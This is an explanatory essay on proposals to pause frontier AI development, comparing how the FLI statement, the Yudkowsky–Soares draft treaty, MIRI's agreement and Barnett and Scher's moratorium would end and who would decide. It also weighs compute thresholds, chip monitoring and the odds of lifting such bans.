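By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under the agreement, new general models would use less than a tenth as much computation as those. Researchers could still study existing models, but the agreement is meant to stop development before anyone has AGI that could automate AI research. They would therefore miss the rapid safety progress that Bostrom expects from work on a finished system. They might learn much less in ten years under the agreement than in one year with such a system, but they would also avoid the danger of creating it.

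Barnett and Scher mention a possible compromise in which one secure, closely monitored international project continues cautiously while everyone else stops. This would let people keep learning and give the halt a natural way to end, but it would also concentrate enormous power in one place. Barnett and Scher ask what international controls could make the project democratic, but they don't propose an answer.

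Whether a halt keeps both choices open also depends on what happens to the equipment. Scher and colleagues would keep existing AI chips running in monitored buildings so that people could still use current AI. Keeping the chips makes it easier to end the halt properly, but also easier to break it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the ban might need ten years or more to rebuild. Other countries would have more time to stop it, but a careful restart would be just as slow.

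### Building the means to stop first

Governments could also prepare to halt AI without halting it yet. Barnett and Scher call the necessary laws, institutions and monitoring equipment an "Off Switch". They think AI development will eventually have to stop, but for now they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to Halt". The switch could have several levels, so governments could stop only certain activities or stop for only a limited time. This is close to Carlsmith's idea of building the brakes.

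The proposal avoids much of the argument about stagnation because developers can continue until somebody uses the switch. Someone who thinks a launch has a 5 per cent chance of disaster and someone who thinks the chance is 90 per cent could both support the proposal, since each expects to learn more. The monitoring would cost money and create some risk of abuse, which might still deter the more optimistic person.

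Knowing when to stop is harder. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities, so governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late. Yudkowsky and Soares share this worry. In the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they say they don't recommend first building the ability to stop, because the situation may not become clearer in time.

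The option also loses value as AI takes less computation to build. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. They would require monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If this trend continues, work that needs 16 H100s today would in four years need about a fifth of one H100, roughly the power of a home computer. If governments build an off switch but let algorithms improve freely, the switch may eventually stop little AI development.

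### How would the current proposals end?

Four recent proposals give different answers about when a halt should end and who should decide.

| Proposal | Ending condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, Future of Life Institute | Scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably", and there is "strong public buy-in" | Nobody named |
| Draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | None: "The Treaty shall be of unlimited duration" | Every member country |
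| MIRI's agreement, Scher and colleagues | When conditions "are no longer catastrophically dangerous" | At first, the United States and China |
| Long-term moratorium, Barnett and Scher | "justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe" | Left open |

The October 2025 statement is a short public appeal, so it leaves out details that a law would need. Its scientific condition could be met if governments said how to measure it. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Governments might declare a consensus once fewer than one researcher in ten saw that much risk. But researchers would have to judge a system that nobody had built, and some might never be satisfied.

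The public condition is also less demanding than it may seem. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' polling, 64 per cent of people agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Since the statement allows for lifting the ban, many of the 64 per cent might accept superintelligence once scientists thought it was safe. But because both conditions must be met, a frightened public could keep the ban in place after scientists had agreed. Anyone who thinks a launch needs the world's consent will see this as an advantage, but under maxipok it is another way for the halt to become permanent.

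Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty sets no condition for ending the halt, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. The closest it comes is in the preamble, which calls for preventing superintelligence "under present conditions". Bostrom reports that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition. The treaty doesn't mention this team, whose members would take at least two decades to be born and grow up.

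Unlimited duration is standard wording for an arms treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same phrase, as its text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site shows. But the governments that banned chemical weapons didn't hope to use them safely one day. If governments that ban AI want to lift the ban eventually, they need to say so in the treaty, because later governments may not share their intentions or even remember them.

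Member countries would review the treaty every three years to see whether it was achieving its purposes, but they would not have to consider whether the ban was still necessary. Emergency changes to the technical limits, by contrast, would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved them. The drafters therefore used an expiry date where they feared officials might overreact, but not for the ban itself.

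The rules for changing the treaty would also make it very hard to lift. Suppose each country independently had a 1 per cent chance of refusing even when the evidence of safety was good. If 191 countries belonged, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the chance that none refused would be only about 15 per cent. Real governments influence each other and can bargain with a country that holds out, so the chance might be considerably higher. The draft also counts silence as consent when the council recommends a change to every country, so the change takes effect unless one of them objects within 90 days.

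The council could loosen the training limits by a simple majority, so governments could allow larger models in stages and learn from each one, as Carlsmith suggests. They would need unanimous agreement only for the last step, superintelligence itself.

MIRI's agreement is easier to lift because only the members of its executive council, at first the United States and China, have a veto. If each had the same 1 per cent chance of refusing, both would agree about 98 per cent of the time. That estimate is too optimistic, since either might refuse for fear that the other would win the race after a restart. This arrangement would also let two governments take an enormous risk on behalf of everyone else. Other countries could recommend changes, but the council would not have to accept them.

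Scher and colleagues do suggest some conditions for lifting the halt, though they leave the details open:

- Researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in making AI do what people intend.
- There is an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- An internationally monitored project is ready to proceed with due caution.

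Inspectors could check the first and last conditions fairly easily. The second has the same weakness as the statement's scientific condition. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and international stability, and each addition would make the halt harder to end. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of being met within 30 years, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all four in that time would be about 41 per cent. With three more, it would fall to about 21 per cent. Progress on one condition would probably help with others, so the real figures should be higher, but a long list would still be a serious obstacle to ending the halt.

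The halt might also end before anyone met these conditions. According to the same report, leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they thought a secret project was close to success, they might end the agreement and build it, even though doing so was still very dangerous.

Barnett and Scher's condition is the hardest to assess. They ask for confidence, which can fall short of certainty. But they say researchers don't yet have even a theoretical plan for solving the main safety problems, which makes it impossible to specify now what evidence would be enough. They think the moratorium should last as long as necessary, whether years, decades or centuries.

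None of the four proposals includes both a testable condition and a body required to test it at set times. The three-yearly reviews in the two draft treaties could provide both if each review had to include a published finding on every condition and end with a vote on whether to continue the halt. The reviewers should not come only from the agency that enforces the ban, whose staff could lose their jobs if it were lifted, or only from the companies that would profit from a launch.
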